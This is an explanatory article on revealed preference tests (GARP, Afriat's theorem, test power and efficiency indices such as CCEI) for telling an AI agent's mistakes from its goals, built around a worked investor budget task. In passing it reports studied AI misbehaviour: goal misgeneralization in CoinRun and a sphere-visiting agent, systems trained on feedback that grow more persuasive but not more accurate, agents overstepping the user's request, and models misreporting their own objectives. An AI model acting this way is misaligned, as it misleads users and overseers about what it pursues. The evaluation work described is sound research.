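# Telling an AI's mistakes from its goals with revealed preference tests

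## What is the difference between a mistake and a different goal?

Revealed preference tests check whether a set of choices could have come from maximising a single objective. Economists developed them to study what people buy, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots. One reason is that when an AI system chooses badly, the people responsible for it need to know whether it made a mistake while pursuing the right goal or was pursuing a different goal.

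In this literature, an *agent* is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm, or a program that books flights. Its *objective* is the goal its choices serve. Economists write an objective as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. In much of the theory only the ranking matters, so two functions that rank all outcomes in the same order describe the same objective.

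None of this requires the agent to calculate utilities or know that it has any. Paul Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), points out that a physicist can describe a falling apple as following the path that minimises a certain quantity without concluding that the apple deliberates. The description is useful because it predicts where the apple goes. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

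### Two ways to choose badly

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a cheap, nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have paid more to avoid but never mentioned. Another agent might weigh layovers against price exactly as the traveller would, but misread an arrival time and buy the same ticket. The first agent fails because it doesn't share the traveller's preference about layovers, and the second fails because it gets a fact wrong.

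The *intended objective* is the utility function that the person who set the task wants the agent to maximise. A *competence failure* is a bad choice by an agent that has the intended objective but miscalculates, misreads or holds a false belief. A *goal failure* is a bad choice by an agent pursuing a different objective. The agent that misread the arrival time shows a competence failure, and the agent that looked only at price shows a goal failure, even though it did what the traveller literally asked.

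As that example suggests, a goal failure need not involve an AI with wishes of its own. Ellis and Huang attribute this kind of misalignment to people's difficulty in saying what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same problem as one way a system can end up with the wrong goal, with a developer or user supplying an imperfect stand-in for what they intended. The report cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. The other way the report describes arises in training, where a model may draw the wrong general lesson even from correct feedback.

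The standard example of that route comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to get past the obstacles and enemies to the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

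During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had required the same moves, so the rewards could not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if the training situations are ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one once the situations change.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one system. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed the new partner, and it collected repeated penalties.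 This competent failure did more damage, since the agent's score ended far below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

### Why the remedy differs

An agent with the right objective and a wrong belief needs better information. If it has the facts but gets the arithmetic wrong, it needs more ability, which could come from a stronger model, more time to reason or a calculator. None of this helps an agent with the wrong objective, and some of it may hurt by making the agent better at pursuing that objective. That agent needs different instructions or different training. In CoinRun, more skill at jumping over obstacles would only have brought the agent to the end of the level sooner. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

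The same distinction arises in medical diagnosis, a setting closer to how people use AI today. If a language model reads a sick patient's record and declares the patient healthy, it may have underestimated the probability of illness, or it may have had the probability right but treated a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate prompt for each possibility. One supplied the correct probability of illness, to change the model's beliefs. Another specified how much a missed illness, a false alarm and a decision to defer should each count, to change its preferences. Choosing the right prompt therefore depends on correctly identifying the cause of the misdiagnosis.

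*No More, No Less* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that making models more capable will fix goal failures as well as mistakes. It tested agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The testers planted extra instructions for the agents to find, some useful for the task and others irrelevant to the user's request. The agents' ability to complete the task was only weakly related to their restraint in doing only that task. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent in the test but did comparatively poorly on restraint, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly as well on restraint as on capability. In many cases the agents were still doing the user's task but went wrong by doing more than the user had asked.

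Even when we can see the whole episode, it can be hard to tell whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or a different goal. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. They then gave it expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2. Gopher asked, "What's 6?", although the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a goal the model had picked up from the examples, which was to ask at least one question before answering. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the model misread what the examples were meant to teach. One odd answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

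### Inferring objectives from choices

Asking a model what it is trying to do is unreliable, because models describe their own objectives poorly. Yamin and colleagues asked four language models how they weighed different diagnostic errors, then checked whether the stated weights, combined with each model's own probability estimates, matched its actual decisions. They matched in 24% to 58% of cases. The lowest figure is worse than guessing among the three possible actions, which would match a third of the time. Weights that the researchers inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%, though they had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions. Even without that comparison, the self-reports would be a weak guide.

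Inferring objectives from decisions is an old idea in economics, and Samuelson introduced its modern form in 1938. He thought the utility theory of the time was nearly empty. By his account, economists claimed that people maximise their satisfaction, but counted whatever people did as maximising it, so no behaviour could contradict the claim. Samuelson wanted a version that observation could refute, and he realised that two observations might be enough. If someone buys one collection of goods at one set of prices and a different collection at another, the two purchases can contradict the claim that this person is maximising anything.

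A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who picks one bundle when another was also available, for instance because the other cost less, reveals a preference for the bundle picked. Prices and the consumer's *budget*, the sum available to spend, therefore determine which bundles the consumer could have bought but turned down. With enough of these comparisons, we can begin to work out how the consumer ranks the bundles, if the consumer has a ranking at all.

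Revealed preference tests appeal to evaluators of AI because they require little besides the model's choices. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a tester can invent the choice problems, put them to a model and check the answers against each other, with no answer key or human ratings. The tester doesn't need the model's account of its motives either. People tire of such exercises, but a model will answer thousands of questions cheaply. But Andrews is equally clear that choices can be perfectly consistent with each other and still serve a terrible objective.

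Some evidence suggests that artificial agents' choices follow a stable ranking, at least in small environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then placed them in mazes with two objects to see which they reached first. The agents had not been trained to choose between unfamiliar pairs. Even so, a single score for each object, assigned separately for each agent, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The result shows that the method can work on trained agents, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works on language models, because choosing between coloured shapes in a maze is very different from making financial or medical decisions.

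Language models add a complication because they may make a different choice when asked the same question again. A model writes its answer by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment of text, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating until the answer is complete. Its "choice" is whatever the finished text states, so it can vary from run to run.

### An investor with 12 credits

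The usual test for a language model is a *budget task*. The tester gives the model a role, asks it to divide a fixed budget between goods at stated prices, then changes the prices and asks again. One small budget task will illustrate all the methods that follow.

An investing agent has 12 credits and can buy two assets, A and B. Exactly one of two equally likely states, also called A and B, will occur. Each unit of an asset pays one credit if the state with the same letter occurs and nothing otherwise. If the agent buys *a* units of asset A and *b* units of asset B, its bundle is (*a*, *b*), and it will receive *a* credits in state A or *b* credits in state B.

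The person who set the task wants the agent to maximise the expected logarithm of the payoff:

½ log *a* + ½ log *b*

The logarithm makes each additional credit worth less than the one before, so this investor dislikes lopsided bundles. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would put everything into the cheaper asset and end up with nothing half the time. The formula equals ½ log(*ab*), which rises with *ab*, so maximising it is the same as maximising the product *a* × *b*.

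Suppose asset A costs 1 credit and asset B costs 2, written as prices (1, 2). If the agent spends its whole budget of 12 credits, then *a* = 12 − 2*b*, and the product is *b*(12 − 2*b*). This is largest at *b* = 3, so the right choice is (6, 3), with a product of 18. Other bundles, such as (4, 4) and (8, 2), also cost 12 credits but give a product of only 16. At prices (2, 1), the quantities are swapped and the right choice is (3, 6).

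Now suppose that two agents face these prices and neither buys the right bundle. Their choices are Record 1 and Record 2.

| | Right choice | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | (6, 3) | (3, 4.5) | (2, 5) |
| Prices (2, 1) | (3, 6) | (1.5, 9) | (5, 2) |
| Product *a* × *b*, at either prices | 18 | 13.5 | 10 |

Every bundle in the table costs exactly 12 credits, so neither agent overspent or left money unused. Under the intended objective, the best choice is worth the same as a guaranteed payoff of about 4.24 credits (the square root of 18). By the same measure, the bundles in Record 1 are worth about 3.67 credits and those in Record 2 about 3.16.

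In Record 1, the agent put 9 of its 12 credits into asset B both times, whatever the price. It may have had a goal that gives extra weight to payoffs in state B, or it may have wrongly believed that state B was more likely. In Record 2, the agent put 10 of its 12 credits into whichever asset was more expensive. It may have mixed up the two prices, had a goal that makes expensive assets attractive, or had no stable goal. Record 2 costs the investor more, but we can't tell from the size of the loss which kind of failure caused it.

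## How can choices be tested for any consistent goal?

The choices in both Record 1 and Record 2 leave the investor worse off, but only one of the records could have come from an agent with a fixed goal. We can tell which by comparing what the agent bought with what else it could have bought.

If an agent bought bundle *x* when bundle *y* would have cost no more, then *x* is *directly revealed preferred* to *y*. The preference is strict if *y* would have cost less, because the agent could have bought *y* and spent the change on a little more of everything. If *y* would have cost more, the choice doesn't show how the agent ranks the two, since it may have liked *y* better but been unable to afford it.

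We can also join these comparisons into chains. If *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y*, and *y* to *z*, then *x* is *revealed preferred* to *z*, even if the agent never had to choose between *x* and *z*. Here is a case where the chain matters. A shopper has 2 credits on each of three days:

- On Monday she buys an apple for 2, when a pear costs 1 and a plum costs 3.
- On Tuesday she buys a pear for 2, when a plum costs 1 and an apple costs 3.
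- On Wednesday she buys a plum for 2, when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 3.

Any two of these purchases are consistent with each other, but together they would require ranking the apple above the pear, the pear above the plum and the plum above the apple, which is impossible.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all such circles. It requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, then the agent never chose *y* when *x* was strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat introduced an equivalent condition, "cyclical consistency", in 1967, and Hal Varian named it GARP in 1982, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024).

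With only two goods, every circle contains a pair of choices that contradict each other, so checking pairs is enough. With three or more goods, a circle can contain no such pair, so checking pairs can miss it. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had 168 people each make 50 choices among three assets. Of these people, 23 had circles with no contradictory pair, but all 23 also had contradictory pairs elsewhere in their choices, so checking only pairs would have found the same people inconsistent as checking for all circles.

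### Running the test

Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe a method with three steps, which Varian proposed:

1. Work out what each bundle would have cost at the prices of every other choice. Whenever the agent could have afforded *y* but bought *x*, record that *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y*.
2. Add the chains. Take each bundle in turn as a possible link, and whenever *x* stands above the link and the link stands above *y*, record *x* above *y* as well. One pass through all the bundles finds every chain.
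3. For each *x* that now stands above some *y*, check whether *x* was strictly cheaper than *y* when the agent bought *y*. A single case is enough to violate GARP.

With 100 choices, the second step takes about a million elementary operations, which a computer can do quickly. With two choices, we can do the test by hand. The agent spent 12 credits each time, so we only need to know whether the other bundle would have cost more or less than 12.

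| | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the second bundle at the first prices | 19.5 | 9 |
| Cost of the first bundle at the second prices | 10.5 | 9 |

In Record 1, the agent could not have afforded its second bundle, (1.5, 9), at the first prices. At the second prices, it could have afforded its first bundle, (3, 4.5), with 1.5 credits to spare. The second bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the first, but not vice versa, so GARP holds.

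In Record 2, the agent bought (2, 5) when it could have bought (5, 2) for 9 credits, with 3 to spare. It also bought (5, 2) when it could have bought (2, 5) for the same amount, again with 3 to spare. Each bundle would have to rank strictly above the other, so the choices violate GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximises a utility function will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that every one of those choices maximises. Economists call such choices *rationalizable*.

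To state the theorem, number the choices and write *x*ₜ for the bundle the agent bought on occasion *t*, and *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ for what bundle *x*ₛ would cost at the prices of occasion *t*. The theorem states that the following are equivalent:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *U*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per choice, such that for every pair *s* and *t*,
 *U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).
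- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every choice maximises within its budget.

The inequalities in the middle are the *Afriat inequalities*. We can read *U*ₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *t*, and the multiplier λₜ as the extra utility one more credit would have brought then. *Concave* means roughly that each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before. If we draw a straight line through a point on a concave function, using the slope there, the function never rises above the line. The right-hand side of each inequality is such a line, with the difference in cost as the horizontal distance from that point.

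The proof goes round in a circle, and each step is short enough to follow.

**From a utility function to GARP.** If the agent bought *x* when it could afford *y*, then *x* has at least as much utility as *y*, and strictly more if *y* was cheaper. Around a cycle of such choices, utility can never rise, and it must fall at any step where the next bundle was cheaper. But a cycle ends at the bundle where it began, so utility can't fall along the way. No cycle can therefore contain such a step, which is what GARP requires.

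**From GARP to the inequalities.** GARP rules out circles with a strict step, so we can rank the bundles, with ties where necessary, such that no bundle is revealed preferred to one above it. We give the top bundle any utility and any positive multiplier. Moving down, we give each bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities set by the bundles above it, then a multiplier large enough to satisfy its own inequalities with respect to those bundles. A large enough multiplier always exists because the agent couldn't afford any of the higher bundles when it bought this one. The cost difference is therefore positive, and raising the multiplier makes the right-hand side as large as we like. Tied bundles get the same utility.

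A solution to the inequalities can be turned into a utility function. Each choice gives a linear formula, *U*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ), that assigns a value to any bundle *x*. The utility of *x* is the smallest of these values. This function is continuous, increasing and concave, and Polisson and Quah verify that each observed choice has the highest utility among the affordable bundles.

In Record 1, the second bundle goes on top. Give it utility 2 and multiplier 1. The first bundle's utility can then be at most 2 + (10.5 − 12) = 0.5, so 0 will do. Its multiplier must satisfy 2 ≤ 0 + λ₁(19.5 − 12), and λ₁ = 1 is more than enough. With utilities 0 and 2 and both multipliers equal to 1, the utility of any bundle (*a*, *b*) is the smaller of

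*a* + 2*b* − 12 and 2*a* + *b* − 10.

At the first prices, no affordable bundle makes *a* + 2*b* larger than 12, so none has utility above 0, and the chosen bundle (3, 4.5) has utility 0. At the second prices, no affordable bundle has utility above 2, and the chosen bundle (1.5, 9) has utility 2, so both choices maximise the function.

In Record 2, the same inequalities are *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 3λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both multipliers are positive, so no utility function fits the choices in this record.

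The theorem considers only utility functions for which every bundle has a slightly better one nearby. This rules out agents that are indifferent between all bundles. Such an agent "maximises" its utility whatever it does, so if we allowed its utility function, every record would pass and we would be back with the empty theory that Samuelson complained about. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out, we can't test for concavity within this class using choices from ordinary budgets, because if any function in the class fits the choices, a concave one fits them too. For example, an agent that loves gambling and maximises *a*² + *b*² puts all 12 credits into the cheaper asset. An agent that is indifferent to risk and maximises *a* + *b* does the same, so we can't tell them apart with budget tasks like ours.

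### Passing the test and failing the user

Record 1 satisfies GARP even though it serves the investor badly, because the intended objective appears nowhere in the test.

More than one utility function fits Record 1. Under the one we just built, the agent is indifferent between the bundles in Record 1 and the right choices, since (6, 3) also has utility 0 and (3, 6) also has utility 2. Another function, ¼ log *a* + ¾ log *b*, makes the bundles in Record 1 strictly better than anything else the agent could have afforded. Both rationalize the record, but only the second implies that the agent would have minded buying what the investor wanted. Andrews points out more generally that many different utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

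GARP also does not take the odds into account. At the first prices, the agent in Record 1 bought 3 units of A and 4.5 units of B, the more expensive asset. It could have swapped the quantities and bought (4.5, 3) for 10.5 credits. Since the two states are equally likely, the swapped bundle offers the same chances of the same payoffs and leaves 1.5 credits over. Dembo and colleagues treat buying less of the cheaper asset when the states are equally likely as incompatible with any sensible utility function. GARP allows it because it treats A and B as two separate goods, such as apples and pears.

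Choices can pass GARP even when no single set of probabilities can explain them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three assets. State 2 has a known probability of one third, and states 1 and 3 share the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. An investor buys more of asset 2 than of the cheaper asset 1 on one occasion, and more of asset 2 than of the cheaper asset 3 on another. The first purchase makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below one third, and the second only if state 3 does. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities must add up to two thirds. The choices still pass GARP because the investor could not afford either bundle when buying the other.

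### How often would a random agent pass?

A pass may be weak evidence that an agent has any consistent goal. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, note that a pass could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. The *power* of a test is the probability that an agent that is not maximising anything will fail it.

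Our two budget lines cross at (4, 4), which costs 12 credits at either set of prices. To violate GARP, an agent must buy more than 4 units of the expensive asset on both occasions, which means spending more than 8 of its 12 credits on it each time. An agent that picks a point uniformly at random along each budget line does this with probability one third on each occasion, so it violates GARP with probability one ninth.

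An agent with no goal would therefore pass this test eight times out of nine. If we initially thought the agent in Record 1 was equally likely to be a maximiser or a random chooser, its pass should raise our confidence that it is a maximiser from 50% to only about 53%. A failure is far more informative, because an agent that maximises a fixed utility function without error cannot fail.

Most tests involve too many budgets to calculate by hand how often random choices would violate GARP. Stephen Bronars proposed the standard solution in 1987, building on Gary Becker's earlier idea of consumers who choose at random. A computer makes thousands of sets of random choices from the budgets that the real subjects faced. The fraction of these sets that violate GARP is the *Bronars power* of the test.

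The answer depends on what kind of goalless agent we assume, and Crawford and De Rock note that there is no obvious benchmark. Few real agents spread their choices evenly over everything they can afford. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) develops several new measures of power, including one that draws the simulated choices from those that real subjects made. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2019) instead considers consumers who allocate only part of their spending at random. This seems closer to a capable AI agent that makes occasional mistakes, and such an agent is much harder to detect. Suppose ours spends half its budget exactly as the investor would want, with 3 credits on each asset, and divides the other 6 at random. It would spend more than 8 credits on the expensive asset only one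 time in six, and would violate GARP only one time in 36.

We can also measure how close a record came to failing the test. Crawford and De Rock describe an index of how much the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared. In Record 1, the agent would have needed 19.5 credits instead of 12 to afford its second bundle at the first prices, an increase of 62.5%. By that measure, the test was not at all sensitive to this agent's choices.

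### More budgets and more goods

The simplest way to increase power is to ask more questions. Suppose our random agent faces each of the two budgets five times. It violates GARP if it overspends on the expensive asset at least once at each set of prices, which happens with probability (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75%. If it faces each budget ten times, the probability is about 97%. Varying the prices can also increase power. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used varied prices to test a language model, and 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP in the same design.

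Extra budgets help only if their budget lines cross. If the agent had 12 credits on one occasion and 30 on the other at our two sets of prices, every bundle on the smaller budget line would cost at most 24 credits at the other prices. The agent could never contradict itself, because it could afford all of those bundles with the larger budget and have credits left over. This is a common problem with data on real shopping, where incomes change along with prices, but a tester who invents the budgets can avoid it.

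In the long run, adding goods makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of budgets and under mild conditions on prices, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, the share rises from 82% with two goods to 95% with three. This happens because a circle of contradictory choices requires the agent to concentrate its spending on particular goods. Random spending tends to be spread thinly when there are many goods, so it is rarely concentrated enough on the right ones.

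The test catches fewer random choices as the number of goods grows, and adding budgets slows this loss but doesn't stop it. When Crawford and Tian simulated prices that varied as much as those in American grocery data, more than 90% of random choices from ten budgets passed the test once there were nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. Designing the budgets better helped more than adding them. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, 60% of random choices passed under a layout common in laboratory experiments, compared with 99% under the grocery-like prices.

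A third good can weaken a GARP test while making it easier to tell one kind of objective from another. Dembo and colleagues chose three assets over two partly to gain power in a stricter test, of whether choices fit some *expected utility* function, which values each possible payoff and weights it by its probability. They simulated people who chose at random but whose choices still fitted some utility function that treats equally likely states alike. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit to expected utility, more than 80% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 with two assets, but just over 20% did with three. A tester should therefore work out the power of the particular test they plan to run.

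### Combining pass rates with power

When many agents take a test, or one model takes it many times, we can report a *pass rate*, the share of records that satisfy GARP. By itself this number is easy to inflate with an undemanding test. Beatty and Crawford therefore use a measure of *predictive success* based on work by the game theorist Reinhard Selten:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power)

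The term in brackets is the pass rate we would expect from random choice. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the agents passed about as often as random choosers would.

On our two budgets, a group of agents that all passed would have a predictive success of 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If 90% of them passed, the figure would be about 0.01, so even a high pass rate would be almost no evidence of a consistent goal. With ten rounds at each set of prices, a 90% pass rate would give about 0.87. Selten derived the formula from axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas. Whichever formula we use, we need both numbers to interpret the result.

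Well-designed tests are not easy for people to pass. In *Ever Since Allais*, only 27 of 168 people (16%) satisfied GARP exactly over their 50 choices. Most of the others came fairly close, so researchers usually report how far a set of choices falls short as well as whether it passes.

### Rules that pass without deliberation

High power rules out random choice as an explanation for a pass, but it does not rule out a simple habit, such as always spending half the budget on each asset. At prices (1, 2), an agent with this habit spends 6 credits on A and 6 on B and gets (6, 3). At prices (2, 1), it gets (3, 6). The agent makes exactly the right choices just by dividing its budget by two and then dividing each half by the asset's price.

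The same is true of any fixed split. Suppose one agent always spends a share *s* of its budget on A and the rest on B, while another maximises *s* log *a* + (1 − *s*) log *b*. For the maximiser, one more credit spent on A adds *s* divided by the amount already spent on A, and one more spent on B adds 1 − *s* divided by the amount already spent on B. These gains must be equal at the best bundle, since otherwise the maximiser could do better by moving money from one asset to the other. It therefore spends in the proportions *s* to 1 − *s*, whatever the prices. An agent that follows the fixed split will therefore satisfy GARP on any number of budgets, however high the test's Bronars power. Record 1 fits this pattern, with a quarter of the budget going to A and three quarters to B.

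Dembo and colleagues found people who chose in much the same way. One subject consistently spent roughly equal amounts on all three assets, which is consistent with maximising expected log payoffs. Another bought nearly equal quantities of each, as an extremely cautious investor would, and a third put almost everything into the cheapest asset, as someone indifferent to risk would. Any of them could have been weighing risks carefully or following a simple rule. But some equally simple rules fail the test, such as "Put 10 of the 12 credits into the more expensive asset", which produces Record 2.

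A utility function only describes behaviour, so an agent following the half-and-half rule can fairly be said to have the intended objective as long as the tasks stay the same. But if state A becomes four times as likely as state B, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its payoff will spend 80% of its budget on A, while one following the rule will still spend half. A single question with the new odds is therefore enough to tell the two agents apart, which changing only the prices could never do.

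## What does an efficiency score measure?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Record 2 fails, but so would a record whose contradictions involved a hundredth of a credit. The most common measure of how far a record falls short of GARP is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). It runs from 0 to 1, and a record that satisfies GARP scores 1.

### Shrinking the budgets

GARP treats bundle *x* as preferred to bundle *y* whenever the agent bought *x* and could have afforded *y*. Afriat's idea was to count only the clearer cases. We choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count *x* as directly revealed preferred to *y* only if *y* would have cost at most *e* times what the agent spent. With *e* = 0.9, for example, a rejected bundle counts only if it was at least 10% cheaper. Lowering *e* removes comparisons and never adds any, so contradictions disappear as it falls. The CCEI is the largest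 *e* at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of such values, because a record can still fail at the limit itself.)

In Record 2, the agent spent 12 credits each time and could have bought its other bundle for 9, which is 75% of 12. If *e* is above 0.75, both comparisons count and they contradict each other. At 0.75, each budget shrinks to 9 credits, exactly the price of the other bundle. Neither preference is then strict, so the contradiction is gone and the CCEI is 0.75.

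With more choices, a computer can find the score by binary search. It first tests GARP at *e* = 0.5, which Record 2 passes, so the score is at least 0.5. It then tries 0.75 (pass), 0.875 (fail), 0.8125 (fail) and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about 0.001. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives an exact version. The result can change only at values of *e* where some comparison drops out, and 100 choices have at most 9,900 of these. After sorting them, the computer needs about 14 tests to find the right one.

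### Four other indices

The CCEI shrinks every budget by the same proportion, even if only one choice causes the violation. The *Varian index* adjusts each budget separately and by as little as possible. In Record 2, shrinking one of the two budgets by just over 25% is enough, since removing either comparison breaks the circle. The losses are 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.125. Researchers can combine the losses in other ways, such as adding their squares. If they use only the largest loss, they get the CCEI again.

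The *Houtman-Maks index* is the size of the largest group of choices that satisfies GARP, often written as a share of the total. It counts choices rather than money. In Record 2, each choice satisfies GARP alone but the two together do not, so the index is one out of two.

*The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, proposes measuring how much money a trader could extract from the agent. Suppose a trader deals with the agent in Record 2. At the first prices, the trader sells the agent (2, 5) for 12 credits and buys (5, 2) on the market for 9. At the second prices, the trader sells the agent (5, 2) for 12 and buys (2, 5) for 9. The trader now holds the same assets as before and has gained 6 credits. The *money pump index* divides this profit by the agent's total spending on the two purchases, giving 6/24, or 0.25.

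The trader has to make money, or at least break even, in every round. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) explains why with the example of a shopper who buys the bundle (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and the bundle (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). A trader could lose 2 on the first exchange and gain 4 on the second, but the shopper's choices satisfy GARP. She may just want more food during a festive season, when food is expensive.

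A longer record may contain many circles, and researchers usually report the mean or median of their indices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three choices contain three circles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and a mean of about 0.19.

Finally, *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) introduced the *minimum cost index*. It weights each comparison by the amount the agent would have saved by buying the other bundle. The index is the smallest total weight of comparisons whose removal leaves no contradictions, divided by total spending. In Record 2, that smallest total is 3 credits, from removing one comparison, and total spending is 24 credits, so the index is 0.125.

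| Index | What it measures | Record 2 | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Largest common share of every budget at which GARP holds | 0.75 | Fast |
| Varian (mean loss) | Smallest separate cuts to the budgets | 0.125 | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks | Largest consistent group of choices | 1 of 2 | NP-hard |
| Money pump (mean) | Share of spending a trader could extract | 0.25 | NP-hard |
| Minimum cost | Cheapest set of comparisons to discard | 0.125 | NP-hard |

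For an *NP-hard* problem, no known method keeps the running time within a fixed power of the problem's size, so large problems can become unmanageable. Cherchye and colleagues prove that computing the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices is NP-hard, and Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves the same for the minimum cost index. The mean money pump is hard to compute because there can be so many circles. Kader calculates that 25 choices allow more than a trillion potential circles of length ten alone. The largest and smallest money pumps are much easier to find, and Kader estimates the mean by random sampling, which took seconds on the grocery purchases of 396 households. Optimisation software also tends to compute the Varian, Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices quickly in practice. Difficulty of calculation is therefore a weaker reason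 to prefer the CCEI than it once was, at least for records of ordinary size.

Different indices can give the same record very different scores. Suppose an agent faces each of our two budgets 50 times. It buys the right bundle 98 times, but once at each set of prices it puts everything into the more expensive asset. Those two bundles, (0, 6) and (6, 0), would each have cost only 6 credits at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.5. That is worse than the score for Record 2, even though the agent in Record 2 never bought the right bundle. The Houtman-Maks index is 0.99, because dropping just one of the 100 choices makes the rest consistent.

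Suppose another agent spends 8.04 credits on the more expensive asset every time. Each of its choices at one set of prices contradicts each of its choices at the other, but only slightly. Its CCEI is 0.995, but its Houtman-Maks index is 0.5, because the CCEI depends on the worst contradiction and the Houtman-Maks index depends on how many choices are involved in contradictions. Dean and Martin designed their index to respond to both.

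### Is the shortfall wasted money?

Researchers often describe the gap between the CCEI and 1 as waste. Dembo and colleagues, for example, write that a person leaves up to that fraction of each budget "on the table". On this reading, the agent in Record 2 wasted up to 3 of its 12 credits each time.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of wasted money. An agent wastes money if it could have spent less and been just as well off. We need a utility function to judge that, but if the score is below 1, no utility function fits the agent's choices.

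Echenique makes the point with two choices that score 0.8. On our budgets, an agent gets that score by buying (2.4, 4.8) at prices (1, 2) and (4.8, 2.4) at prices (2, 1), since each bundle would have cost 9.6 credits at the other prices. The first time, the agent could have bought (4.8, 2.4) for 2.4 credits less, but it wasted those credits only if it liked (4.8, 2.4) at least as much as what it bought. The only evidence that it did is the second choice, and the first choice is evidence against it.

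Echenique also objects that the score can be a poor guide to which of two agents is more consistent. In his example, Alice and Bob both score 0.8, although one has much less stable preferences than the other. He also shows that the less stable of two agents can score higher.

We can reproduce both results with agents that maximise *s* log *a* + (1 − *s*) log *b*, and so spend a share *s* of their budget on asset A. Let *s* change between the two choices:

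| *s* at prices (1, 2) | *s* at prices (2, 1) | Bundles bought | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | (2.4, 4.8) and (4.8, 2.4) | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | (2.4, 4.8) and (6, 0) | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 1 | (3, 4.5) and (6, 0) | 0.875 |

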